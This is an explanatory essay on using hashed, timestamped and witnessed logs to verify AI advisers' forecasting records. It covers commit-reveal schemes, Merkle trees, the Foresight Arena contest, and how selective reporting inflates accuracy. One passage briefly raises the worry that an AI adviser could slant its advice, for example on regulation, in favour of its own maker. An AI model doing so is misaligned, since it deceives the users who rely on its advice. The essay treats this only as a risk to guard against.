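# Verifiable, timestamped track records as grounds for trusting AI advisers

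## What a track record can tell a user of AI advice

An AI adviser's track record is the set of its past forecasts and recommendations and how each turned out. Doctors and stock pickers have track records too, but few people write them down in full. Software can log every piece of advice as it produces it, and anyone with access to the log can later compare it with events. A verifiable, timestamped record lets an outsider make that comparison without having to trust the developer about when it wrote each entry or whether it deleted any.

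People increasingly ask AI systems for advice on real decisions, and Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects this to grow. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* put high-stakes decisions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that the models often gave a detailed analysis when they lacked the context to give a useful one, so the detail in an answer is weak evidence of its quality.

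In an invented example, a group of hospitals buys gloves, saline, catheters and many other goods from 50 suppliers. Every Monday, an AI adviser estimates the probability that each supplier will miss that week's delivery and advises the group's purchasing manager either to stay with the supplier or to move the order to another. One Monday, it estimates a 30% chance that the glove supplier will miss its delivery and advises switching.

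The manager can't directly check the 30%. The adviser drew on shipping data and news that she has no time to read. If it lists its reasons, she still can't tell whether the list is complete, or whether those reasons support 30% rather than 10%. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Alvin Goldman, 2001) describes the same problem with human experts. A novice usually doesn't know some of the expert's premises, struggles to judge how well they support the conclusion, and doesn't know most of the considerations that might defeat it.

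Talking to the adviser doesn't help much either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued always for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or half and half; the fifth measured how far people still went along with it. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed a model with a helpful history 67% of the time and one with an unhelpful history 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the helpful model had no advantage. The questions were deliberately hard (students in a pretest got 47% of them right), so participants, much like the purchasing manager, had little knowledge of their own to test the advice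 against.

In those experiments, learning how earlier advice had turned out made the difference. Someone who wasn't there for the earlier cases can learn this from a track record. Goldman explains why this works even for an outsider, using the example of a statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether the statement was true, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it is. A novice can therefore find out that someone was repeatedly right about things the novice could not have known, and can infer that the person has some expertise without acquiring any of it.

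Goldman thinks past records may be the best evidence a novice can get, but that novices seldom get it. A juror, for example, can't go and collect the past judgments of two opposing expert witnesses. He adds that many expert achievements are impressive because guessing could hardly have produced them, as when a doctor picks one drug out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers. But a glove delivery either arrives or it doesn't, so someone who guesses will often be right. One correct call about a supplier is therefore weak evidence, and the manager needs many of them and something to compare them with.

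A user could ask a second AI system instead, but Goldman argues that a second expert's opinion adds nothing if that expert is just as likely to echo the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Two products built on the same underlying model may come close to meeting that condition.

### Forecasts and recommendations

The adviser's Monday message has two parts that need separate records. The 30% is a forecast, a probability stated in advance for an outcome that people can later check. "Switch supplier" is a recommendation, advice to take one action rather than another.

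A recommendation depends on costs as well as probabilities. Suppose a missed glove delivery costs the hospitals $20,000 in emergency purchases, moving the order costs $3,000, and the replacement supplier is certain to deliver. Switching then saves money on average whenever the chance of a miss is above 15%, so at 30% the manager should switch. Another hospital group with the same forecast would have to pay $8,000 to switch, so it breaks even at 40% and should stay with its current supplier.

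A good record of forecasts is useful to a purchasing manager who knows her own costs. If the adviser is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the deliveries it rates at 30% risk do fail, then no rule for turning its forecasts into actions does better than treating them as correct. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) starts from that known result and gives a more conservative rule for forecasters that meet only part of the standard. The rule uses whatever the forecaster does guarantee and allows for the ways reality could still differ from the forecast. The record therefore helps the manager judge how literally to take the 30%.

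Recommendations are harder to grade than forecasts. If the manager moves her glove order to another supplier, she never learns whether the old one would have delivered it. Goldman's second example, a repair, has the same problem. He imagines a novice who watches an expert treat a broken air conditioner and sees it recover "faster than untreated systems do". That comparison requires untreated systems, and the manager has only one glove order this week. A vendor may therefore have an excellent record of forecasts but no real evidence about its recommendations, so a buyer should ask whether an advertised figure describes forecasts or recommendations.

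### Five questions about "92% accurate"

The vendor's brochure puts the adviser at "92% accurate". Before that number can guide a purchase, the manager needs answers to five questions.

1. Did the adviser make each call before the outcome? (A vendor can help to prove this by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, with a timestamp.)
2. Is anything missing? A complete record holds every forecast that belonged in it, including the bad ones.
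3. How good were the calls, compared with what a simple rule would have achieved?
4. Did the same system make them that the hospitals would now be using?
5. Do they bear on the next case?

A vendor's accuracy figure can be true without showing how good the adviser's calls were. Suppose 4 of 50 suppliers miss a delivery in a typical week, and the vendor counts a call as right when the adviser put more than half the probability on what then happened. An adviser that rates every supplier at 1% risk every week is right about the other 46, or 92%, without ever warning of a missed delivery. An adviser that flags 14 suppliers a week, catching all four misses and raising ten false alarms, is right about 40, or 80%. A hospital that must not run out of saline might well prefer the second adviser.

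Log entries made or changed after the outcome is known can inflate an adviser's reported accuracy. Suppose an adviser makes 2,600 predictions about deliveries in a year and gets 2,080 right, or 80%. If the vendor rewrites 312 of the 520 wrong predictions once the results are known, the log will contain 2,392 correct predictions, or 92%. Much the same thing can happen without any intent to defraud, as when an engineer fills a gap in the log by rerunning the adviser on a database that already contains the results.

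Deleting wrong calls works about as well. Removing 339 of them, perhaps on the ground that the data feed was unreliable on those days, leaves 2,080 right calls out of 2,261, which is again 92%. Every remaining entry is genuine.

The number may also be accurate and complete but come from a different model or different conditions. The vendor may have earned it last year with a large, expensive model and since moved its customers to a cheaper one under the same product name. Or the number may come from forecasts of stationery deliveries to schools in a quiet year, while the manager wants to know about surgical supplies in a shortage.

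An accuracy figure can hide poor performance on the cases users most need an adviser to catch. *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, concerned a tool advertised as 98.3% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. According to the complaint, the figure came from tests on academic text. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday prose. On non-academic text, the students' best result was 74.5%, and the model was weakest at what customers were paying it to detect, recognising AI-written text only 53.2% of the time.

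The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. Those records help later investigators, but a customer choosing between products still sees only the advertised percentage.

A dispute in Texas more closely resembled the case of the invented hospitals. Pieces, a Dallas company whose AI writes clinical documentation, said its "severe hallucination rate" (seriously false or misleading output) was less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general argued that the company's metrics were inaccurate and may have misled hospitals, Healthcare Dive reported. Pieces denies any wrongdoing and stands by its error rate. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, someone would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. The result would also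 depend heavily on who decided what counted as severe, which the rate alone doesn't show.

### The case for relying on records

Lukas Finnveden made an early argument for building up such records in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), an essay on how AI could help societies find out what is true. He argues that people can test the judgement of AI systems better once such systems have spent longer answering questions that matter in practice and the results are known. If AI forecasters start working on real questions now, people will have more evidence later, when they must decide how far to trust AI on major questions. Finnveden thinks an organisation that builds such systems could gain a useful record too, which matters because any particular model will soon be out of date. He presents all this as a side benefit of work on AI forecasting and describes himself as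 only "somewhat" convinced by such indirect benefits.

One reason for doubt is that people have long been able to track the accuracy of human experts and mostly haven't. In Project Syndicate, Philip Tetlock, who studies expert prediction, described a hopeful view, that competition for media attention weeds out pundits with bad records, and a sceptical one, that the media cater to popular prejudice and fame may even go with worse accuracy. Finnveden expects tracking to be easier for AI, since AI developers already measure their systems numerically and wouldn't need to change their habits much. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) goes further and proposes public reliability ratings, by topic, for people and organisations.

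An organisation can apply the same idea through a rule for how much authority to give an AI system. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested one such rule. The rule gave the AI more authority when the quality of its evidence improved and its stated confidence stayed roughly constant, but barely changed the AI's authority when only its stated confidence changed. The rule was designed to behave this way, so the result is not evidence that managers would do the same when an AI system sounds sure of itself.

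Philosophers have a stronger claim, the track-record argument, which goes back to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. According to this argument, if an authority reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by adopting its answer and setting your own reasons aside, because mixing in your weaker judgement tends to lower your accuracy. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers this argument for AI systems and rejects its conclusion. An adviser that is better on average can still miss something the user knows. If the purchasing manager heard this morning that the glove supplier's drivers have gone on strike, she shouldn't leave the risk at 30%.

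Lange would have users defer to a proven system unless the question lies outside its validated domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. This seems the better position, but users need more than an average from the record to follow it. To apply the first two conditions, the manager has to know which deliveries the record covered and where the errors occurred.

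Philosophers disagree about whether a track record is enough to justify trusting a system when nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. According to Robertson (2025) in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust such a system given a sound inductive basis, while Fan holds that its opacity rules this out. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

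A more practical objection is that an accurate record may not show that an adviser is honest. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin supposed that people would trust an AI model's predictions once everyone could see its amazing forecasting record. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that much depends on whether different parties can verify, themselves or through people they trust, that the AI is honest. Earlier he had imagined someone asking ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, and getting a rule that favours the company. Accurate forecasts on other subjects would do little to settle whether that answer was slanted, since OpenAI had nothing to gain from slanting those forecasts. The purchasing manager would face the same doubt if the adviser's vendor owned a share of the glove supplier it wants her to switch to.

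## Fixing a prediction in time with hashes and timestamps

The manager's first question was whether the adviser made each prediction before the outcome. Cryptographers have had good ways to prove this since the early 1990s. These methods work on any text, even a useless one, so the vendor first has to write an entry that people can later check.

### What a log entry needs

A usable entry for the glove forecast might look like this.

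| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the glove supplier miss this week's delivery? |
| Resolution rule | Yes if the central warehouse has scanned in fewer than 400 cartons by 17:00 on Friday 11 December 2026; void if the hospitals cancel the order |
| Resolution source | The warehouse's receiving log |
| Probability | 30% |
| Deadline for the forecast | 09:00 on Monday 7 December |
| Information available | Shipping data up to 06:00 that Monday, plus live news search |
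| System identifier | Version of the model and of its scaffold, the program around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and searches |

Suppose the adviser had logged only "raised risk of glove problems this week, 30%", and the truck then brought 340 of the 400 cartons on Friday, or didn't arrive until Saturday morning. Because the entry doesn't define "problem", the vendor can decide afterward that this wasn't one, which makes the 30% forecast look better. The timestamp won't resolve the dispute if someone disagrees. Nobody can score the entry, prove that it belongs in the record, or use it to learn about the next delivery.

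Most of the entries in a log can turn out to be too vague to score. World Monitor is a service that produces AI forecasts of political and economic events. In July, its founder reported in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026) that the company had voided 92 of 124 resolved entries because their resolution criteria were too vague to judge cleanly. In October, after an audit, Habib withdrew the post's figures as unreliable, so the 92 is only a rough indication. The audit also found that the company had scored some forecasts using a later probability instead of the first one published, although under its own rules an entry never changes. Any reader with a timestamped copy of the first probability could have caught this.

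The forecast needs its own deadline because news often arrives before the official outcome. If the truck breaks down on Tuesday, a forecast with a Wednesday timestamp comes before Friday's resolution but after the news. The last two fields show a later reader what information the adviser had and which system produced the number.

Every entry also needs one fixed written form, because an extra space changes the hash. *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers for Resource-Constrained Environments* (El Khatabi, 2026) defines such a form for sensor readings. Each record has six data fields in a fixed order, with exact rules for converting them to bytes, and the more readable version of the file doesn't count as evidence. One field holds the sensor's own time, if it supplies one, and another holds the time the receiving station received the reading. A forecast log could usefully record both times, since a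 vendor controls its adviser's clock.

### Committing and revealing

A commitment lets a vendor fix a forecast now and show it later. The vendor may prefer this to publishing every forecast in full on Monday morning, because competitors could copy published forecasts and customers would have less reason to pay for them. Publication can also change the outcome, as when other hospitals see the 30% and rush to buy gloves elsewhere.

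1. The vendor writes the entry in the fixed form.
2. It generates a salt, a long random number, and keeps it secret.
3. It joins the entry and the salt and computes the hash of the two together.
4. It publishes the hash before the deadline.
5. Once secrecy no longer matters, it publishes the entry and the salt.
6. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the one from Monday.

To change the prediction from 30% to 5% afterwards, the vendor would need to find a different entry and salt that produce the same hash. Nobody knows a feasible way to do this for a sound hash function.

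The salt stops people from recovering the text by guessing it and checking each guess against the hash. Suppose the vendor commits to seven forecasts in a single hash, each a whole percentage from 0 to 100, and uses no salt. A competitor who knows the questions and the format has to guess only the seven numbers, which have 101⁷ possible combinations, or about 10¹⁴. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second can test them all in about 30 hours and find the one that matches. If the competitor assumes that each number lies within five points of a known market price, only 11⁷ combinations remain, about 19 million, and the search takes about a fiftieth of a second.

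With a 32-byte salt, the competitor must also guess one of 2²⁵⁶ values, roughly 10⁷⁷, so the search becomes hopeless. The vendor needs a new salt for each commitment, because reusing one it has already revealed would leave the next commitment as easy to search as an unsalted one.

People have sealed predictions this way for years. In *Sealed Predictions*, George quotes a January 2011 post in which a user of the LessWrong forum published the hash of a prediction whose subject they weren't ready to discuss. The user chose the hash function SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a new log should use a stronger function such as SHA-256. George built a web app that salts each claim and reveals it on a set date. The app's server sees each claim before encrypting it, and George could decrypt claims early, so users have to trust him to keep them secret.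 A vendor can avoid this by computing its own hashes and keeping its own salts.

### What a timestamp proves

If the manager saved the vendor's hash on Monday morning, she needs no further evidence of when the vendor made its forecast. A hospital that considers buying the adviser next March won't have its own record from that Monday, so it will need evidence from someone else.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the laboratory notebook, whose sewn, numbered pages make it hard to insert an entry later. Digital files lack this safeguard. A timestamping service could sign each file's hash together with the current time, but a dishonest service could sign an earlier date. The paper's solution is to link the certificates, so that each contains the client's hash, the time, a sequence number and data from the previous certificate. The service later gives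 each client the identity of the next one. Anyone who doubts a timestamp can ask that next client for their certificate, which should contain the disputed hash, and can continue down the chain for as long as they like. To back-date a forecast, the service would have to insert it into certificates that other clients already hold. The remaining attack is to fabricate a chain so long that even the most suspicious challenger would stop checking before reaching its end.

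Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service, in which the hash determines, in effect at random, which other users must sign it. If one user in ten is dishonest and each stamp needs 20 signatures, a cheat would have to try about 10²⁰ hashes before one selected only dishonest signers. They noted that a cheat would also have to find a plausible document with that hash. Salted forecasts lose this protection because every new salt gives the same forecast a new hash, so security depends entirely on the number of signers.

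Many organisations now use a timestamp authority, a service specified in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001). A client sends a hash, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The authority never sees the text, and the standard forbids it to name the client in the token. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better. The method is quick and easy, but it depends on the authority being honest and keeping its signing key secure. Anyone who steals the key can produce back-dated tokens, so nobody can trust any token signed with it without further evidence. As one protection, Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two different authorities.

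A vendor can instead record its hash in a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend in blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before, much as in the linked certificates, so anyone changing an old entry would have to redo every later block, and the result would not match the copies others hold. El Khatabi's design uses OpenTimestamps by default, a free service that combines many users' hashes into one and writes it to Bitcoin. Tokens from a timestamp authority are optional. Bitcoin's block times can be off by an hour or more, which would matter for a forecast made ten minutes before a deadline but hardly matters for one made days ahead.

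All these methods prove that a text existed by a certain time. Haber and Stornetta point out that a stamp is generally evidence only that nobody back-dated the document. A stamp doesn't show who wrote the text, since anyone can stamp a forecast they copied. The vendor can sign its entries to show that it stands behind them, but the signature doesn't show who came up with the forecasts.

A timestamp also doesn't show that the text was the only version. On Monday the vendor could commit to two entries, one with the risk at 5% and the other at 60%, get a genuine timestamp for each, and reveal only the more accurate one on Friday. To rule this out, the record needs separate proof that it is complete.

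If someone breaks a hash function, every timestamp that used it becomes doubtful, which matters for a long-range forecast, such as one about 2040. The owner can renew a stamp by getting a new one from a stronger system before the old system fails. Haber and Stornetta first suggested stamping the old certificate again. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) corrected this in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. The new stamp has to cover the document and the certificate together, because anyone who can break the old hash function could find a different document to fit the old certificate.

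### A Merkle tree by hand

The adviser makes 50 forecasts every Monday, and stamping each one separately would be tedious. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company add the hash of each day's documents to a daily log and stamp only the log. When the log is stamped, the company doesn't yet know which documents will later embarrass it, and once it finds out, it can't alter them undetected. Likewise, the vendor can't know on Monday which forecasts will turn out wrong.

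With a plain list, though, the vendor would have to hand over all 50 hashes to prove that one forecast was on it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens the proof. It combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results the same way, until only one hash, the root, remains.

A toy version with two-digit hashes is small enough to work out on paper. It combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 7 and the right one by 13, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. In this example, the entries for gloves, saline, catheters and syringes have the hashes 17, 42, 63 and 25.

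- Gloves and saline: 7 × 17 + 13 × 42 = 665, which gives 65.
- Catheters and syringes: 7 × 63 + 13 × 25 = 766, which gives 66.
- Root: 7 × 65 + 13 × 66 = 1313, which gives 13.

```
                  13
               /      \
            65          66
           /  \        /  \
         17    42    63    25
     gloves saline catheters syringes
```

The vendor publishes and timestamps only the root, 13. If it later rewrites the catheter entry so that the entry's hash becomes 90, the hash of the right-hand pair becomes 55 and the root becomes 70, which doesn't match the published 13.

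**Inclusion proofs.** The manager has the catheter forecast and wants to check whether it is in the log. She computes its hash, 63, and the vendor sends her two more hashes, 25 and 65. She combines 63 with 25 to get 66, then 65 with 66 to get 13, which is the published root. She has seen no other forecast. For a year's 2,600 forecasts, she would need at most 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. But 25 is the hash of the syringe entry, and without a salt she could find that forecast by trying all 101 possible percentages. Each entry therefore needs its own salt, even though the tree combines them all into one root.

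**Consistency proofs.** The next Monday, the vendor adds four more entries, which combine to 52. The new root is 7 × 13 + 13 × 52 = 767, or 67. The manager kept the old root, 13, so she needs only the 52 from the vendor to compute 67 herself. The match shows that the new log contains last week's four entries, unchanged, followed by new ones. If the vendor had changed the catheter entry, the first four entries would combine to 70 and the new root would be 66, which wouldn't match the 67 she computes. The vendor could cheat with two-digit hashes by searching for another number that gives the right sum, but this isn't feasible with 256-bit hashes.

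A public log that offers both kinds of proof is an append-only log. The best-known ones hold the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached, say, a bank's real website. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested, although the logs don't prevent anyone from issuing them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the logs' hash tree and proofs. The tree puts one marker byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The same method works for other kinds of data, and Trillian's *Transparent Logging* is a guide to designing such logs.

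### Different logs for different people

The proofs above compare a log with the root the user has, so they alone can't detect a vendor that keeps two logs and gives different users different roots. The vendor could show the hospitals the log with root 13, and a prospective customer the log with root 70, where the catheter forecast looks better. Each log grows correctly, so it passes every inclusion and consistency check its readers make. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator can cheat in this way and that users therefore have to trust the operator. They leave the remedy to other work.

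The remedy is to make sure everyone sees the same root. Bayer and colleagues proposed printing a root in a newspaper each day, because libraries in many places would keep copies. Users can also save the roots they receive and compare them. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* warns that if no one keeps the old roots, an operator could alter a record and recalculate the whole tree without being detected.

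Independent organisations called witnesses, perhaps universities or auditors, do this checking routinely. Each witness keeps a record of the last root it signed. When the vendor presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. The witness doesn't need to read the forecasts or know anything about gloves. The manager accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

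The number of signatures needed depends on the number of witnesses. Suppose there are five witnesses and the manager requires three signatures. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to cheat by signing both. If she required only two, the vendor could get each root signed by a different pair of witnesses without anyone cheating. If she required four, at least three witnesses would have to cheat, but the vendor couldn't publish a valid root whenever two witnesses were offline. The witnesses also have to be independent, since five departments of the vendor's parent company would be no better than one.

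### Foresight Arena

Foresight Arena, a public contest for AI forecasters, combines most of these parts. It runs on Polygon, a public blockchain that can also run small programs called smart contracts. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes the deployed system, but the scores in the paper come from a simulation.

1. A curator publishes about seven yes/no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The list is on the blockchain and is the same for every contestant.
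2. Each AI agent chooses its probabilities p₁ to pₖ, in hundredths of a percentage point, and a 32-byte salt. It computes the commitment c = keccak256(round number, p₁, …, pₖ, salt), where keccak256 is a hash function, and submits c before the commit deadline.
3. After that deadline, the curator records Polymarket's price for each question, as a baseline for the scores.
4. During the reveal window, each agent sends its probabilities and salt. The contract recomputes the hash and stores the forecasts if it matches.
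5. Once the reveal deadline has passed, anyone can tell the contract to read the outcomes from the system that settles Polymarket's bets. The contract then computes the scores.

Agents can't see each other's forecasts before committing, and none can change its own afterwards. They can still fail to reveal a bad set of forecasts or enter under several names, but those problems concern whether the record is complete. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's software for language-model agents waits by default until the last ten minutes before the commit deadline, so that it has recent information. An agent working this close to the deadline depends on the contract's clock, and a timestamp anchored in Bitcoin would be too imprecise.

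The record covers the question, the probability and the deadline well, out of the fields listed for a log entry. It identifies the system less well, because it ties each forecast to a blockchain address, and whoever controls the address can switch models between rounds. An agent can also upload its reasoning, but that goes to ordinary cloud storage and isn't part of the committed text.

Another gap in the published formula is that the hash covers the round, the forecasts and the salt but not the agent's address. Commitments are public, so a second agent could submit the same hash under its own name without knowing what it contains. When the first agent reveals its forecasts and salt, the second can copy them, and its reveal will also match the hash. Unless the contract rejects repeated hashes, the copier earns the same record as the agent that did the work. Adding the agent's address to the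 hashed text would prevent this, because the copied hash would match only the original agent's reveal.

### A blockchain or a plain log

An agent doesn't have to pay to take part in Foresight Arena. It signs its commitment and sends it to a relayer, a server that submits it to the blockchain and pays the fee. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate the fee at about 0.003 POL (Polygon's currency) for a commitment and 0.01 POL for a reveal, which they call negligible. Even if the hospitals' adviser committed and revealed each of its 2,600 forecasts a year separately, the annual fees would total about 34 POL. It costs more to write the contracts and check them for mistakes like the one that would let an agent copy another's forecasts.

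A plain public log doesn't need a blockchain's contracts or currency. Newer designs publish the log as ordinary static files, which makes it easier and cheaper to run, according to transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*. However, the vendor must find independent witnesses and keep them interested for years. George decided against a blockchain for his app because it would have been slower and more expensive, and might have made the project look like a "crypto app". A hospital's purchasing department might well have the same concerns.

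Users of Foresight Arena still have to trust several parties, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe its outcomes as "trustless". They rely on Polygon's operators to keep the history intact, on the contract's code and on whoever settles the bets. They also rely on the curator, which chooses the questions and supplies the baseline prices. If the curator recorded 50% when the market price was 60%, and the event happened, an agent that forecast 80% would seem to have beaten the market by more than it did. Outsiders can catch such an error, but only if someone compares the recorded prices with Polymarket's own history. The relayer sees only the hash when an agent commits, so it can't leak the forecast, but it could delay the commitment past the deadline. An agent that holds some POL can avoid this by submitting directly.

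Users of a plain log rely on witnesses to expose conflicting versions of the log and on a timestamp authority or blockchain anchor to date its entries. The log's operator can refuse an entry, and readers have to check deadlines and compute scores themselves.

Foresight Arena's design suits a contest among strangers, who need one deadline that binds them all and an organiser who can't favour anyone's entry. The hospitals have one vendor and 50 forecasts a week, so I expect a plain log would suit them better, with a salt for each entry, a few independent witnesses and one root anchored in a public blockchain every Monday before the deadline.

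## Showing that no predictions were left out

Anchoring a root in a public blockchain every Monday and getting independent witnesses to sign it would not prove that the adviser's vendor has no other logs. The vendor could do both and still show the hospitals a worthless record.

Suppose someone opens 1,024 accounts and uses each one to commit to a different prediction of the same ten coin flips. Ten flips have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible outcomes, so exactly one account gets all ten right. The owner drops the other 1,023 and shows a buyer the perfect one, which has a genuine timestamp. If it had been the owner's only account, the chance of a perfect result would have been one in 1,024, and the buyer would be right to take it seriously. But the buyer can't tell from the account whether it was the only one, because nothing in it shows how many others there were.

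In 2014, someone used a simple version of this trick for the football World Cup final between Germany and Argentina. Several hours before the match, the owner of the Twitter account @FifNdhs posted a large number of predictions, and later deleted the wrong ones. Of the five tweets left that evening, one accused FIFA, football's governing body, of corruption. The other four correctly predicted that Germany would win 1–0, that it would win in extra time, that Götze would score and that there would be a goal in the second half of extra time. The account gained more than 45,000 followers, according to IBTimes' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal*. The trick came out because some users had taken screenshots before the deletions. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) passed on a safer method, which is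 to post the guesses from a locked account, delete the wrong ones and only then unlock it.

The statistician Lumley (2014), in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football*, pointed out that Twitter can prove you made a prediction but can't prove you didn't also make a different one. He said a tweet is still good evidence if many people shared it before the event, or if the event was so improbable that a few dozen guesses would probably have missed it. Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semi-final was improbable enough for a tweet predicting it to count, but a goal by Götze was not.

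Forethought expects people to delete statements that have aged badly if public reliability ratings catch on, and suggests tracking who does. That would catch the owner of @FifNdhs if someone was copying the tweets as they appeared, but not the owner of the 1,024 accounts, who never has to delete anything.

### How far luck lifts the best of many

Few forecasters claim a perfect record, and selection usually produces a more believable one. Suppose a developer enters 20 agents in Foresight Arena, which scores them against market prices. None has a true edge, so in the long run their Brier scores would be no better than the market's. Each makes 350 forecasts. If those forecasts typically differ from the market price by 15 percentage points and the events are close to 50-50, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula gives each agent's measured edge a standard error of 0.008, which is roughly how far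 luck will push it up or down. On average, the best of the 20 agents will show an edge of about +0.015.

The general approximation is

apparent edge of the best ≈ true edge + m × s,

where s is the standard error and m is the average size of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It assumes that all K agents are equally good and that their luck is independent.

| Agents tried (K) | m | Apparent edge of the best, if s = 0.008 and the true edge is zero |
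|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.026 |

For other values of K, m is approximately the (K − 0.375)/(K + 0.25) quantile of the standard normal distribution. The better-known formula √(2 ln K) is an upper limit and is much too high for small K, giving 2.45 instead of 1.87 for 20 agents.

The first few extra agents help a cheat the most. Going from one agent to five adds 0.009, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.006. A longer record weakens the trick, since quadrupling the number of forecasts halves s. Similarity between the agents also weakens it, and agents built on one model will tend to be wrong together. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 agents shows about +0.011.

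An ordinary significance test doesn't protect the buyer, because with 20 independent agents, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test by luck is 64%. The winner passes such a test, since luck alone would lift a single agent to +0.015 only about 3% of the time. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) proves a general version of the remedy for leaderboards, which is to require stronger evidence in proportion to the number of variants the developer tried. If a 1-in-20 risk of a false claim is acceptable for one variant, the best of 20 must pass a test with a 1-in-400 risk. This works even if the developer creates new variants as results come in, as long as the maximum number was fixed at the start.

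A buyer usually doesn't know the number of variants, so she can't make this correction. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead ask how many hidden attempts would be enough to undermine a published lead. The same approach works for forecasts. An agent with a measured edge of +0.02 after 350 forecasts still passes a 5% test if its developer secretly tried up to eight independent agents, but not if there were nine. With an edge of +0.03, it would still pass if there were more than 500. The purchasing manager can probably judge whether the vendor could plausibly have tried nine.

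Real variants are rarely independent. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants set the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how correlated their scores are. An outsider can't measure that correlation for variants the developer never released. Yang and Chen also examined 394 leads of one model over the next on a public leaderboard and found that 391 lacked statistical support, even before allowing for hidden attempts. A buyer should therefore check that a lead is larger than noise before worrying about what the vendor might have hidden.

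### Five kinds of omission

The vendor of the hospitals' adviser could leave out unfavourable results in several ways, which leave different traces.

- **Dropped forecasts.** The adviser rates the saline supplier at 5% risk, and the vendor never logs it, or declares the entry void after the delivery fails.
- **Withheld reveals.** The vendor commits to a forecast on Monday and never publishes the text behind the hash.
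- **Extra accounts.** The vendor runs several logs under different names and shows the manager only the best.
- **Abandoned products.** The vendor sells three advisers openly, withdraws two that did badly, and advertises the record of the third.
- **Private trials.** Before launch, the vendor tries 20 versions on real deliveries, picks the one with the best score, and presents that score as the product's track record.

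A withheld reveal is the easiest omission to notice, because the hash stays public with no prediction to match it. Former customers may remember an abandoned product. Extra accounts are visible too, but nothing links them to each other. A private trial may leave no public trace.

Withholding predictions can distort a record much more than running extra accounts does. Suppose an agent with no edge enters 50 rounds of seven questions and can see the outcomes before it has to reveal its predictions. If it reveals only the rounds in which it beat the market, about half of them, its record will show an average edge of about +0.045, three times what the best of 20 complete records would show.

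Foresight Arena makes it harder for agents to reveal only their successful predictions, because it closes the reveal window before its contract reads the outcomes. But an agent can still see how prices have moved since it committed, and not reveal its prediction if they have moved against it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe no penalty for a missed reveal. They say that the system gives agents a record that "cannot be falsified or selectively reported", but as they describe it, readers would have to compare the number of commitments each agent made with the number it revealed to detect selective reporting.

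The contest's stated defence against extra accounts is also weak. Its relayer accepts one commitment and one reveal per agent per round. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this "Sybil resistance", after the Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. The limit stops one address from flooding the relayer, but one developer can still run 20 agents, because anyone can create as many blockchain addresses as they like and register each as an agent.

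The cost also wouldn't deter anyone. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that a language-model agent costs between $0.02 and $0.30 per round in model fees, depending on the model. Entering 20 agents in all 50 rounds would cost about $20 to $300. A developer could save most of that by running the model once per round and making small random changes to its forecasts for the other 19 agents.

### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

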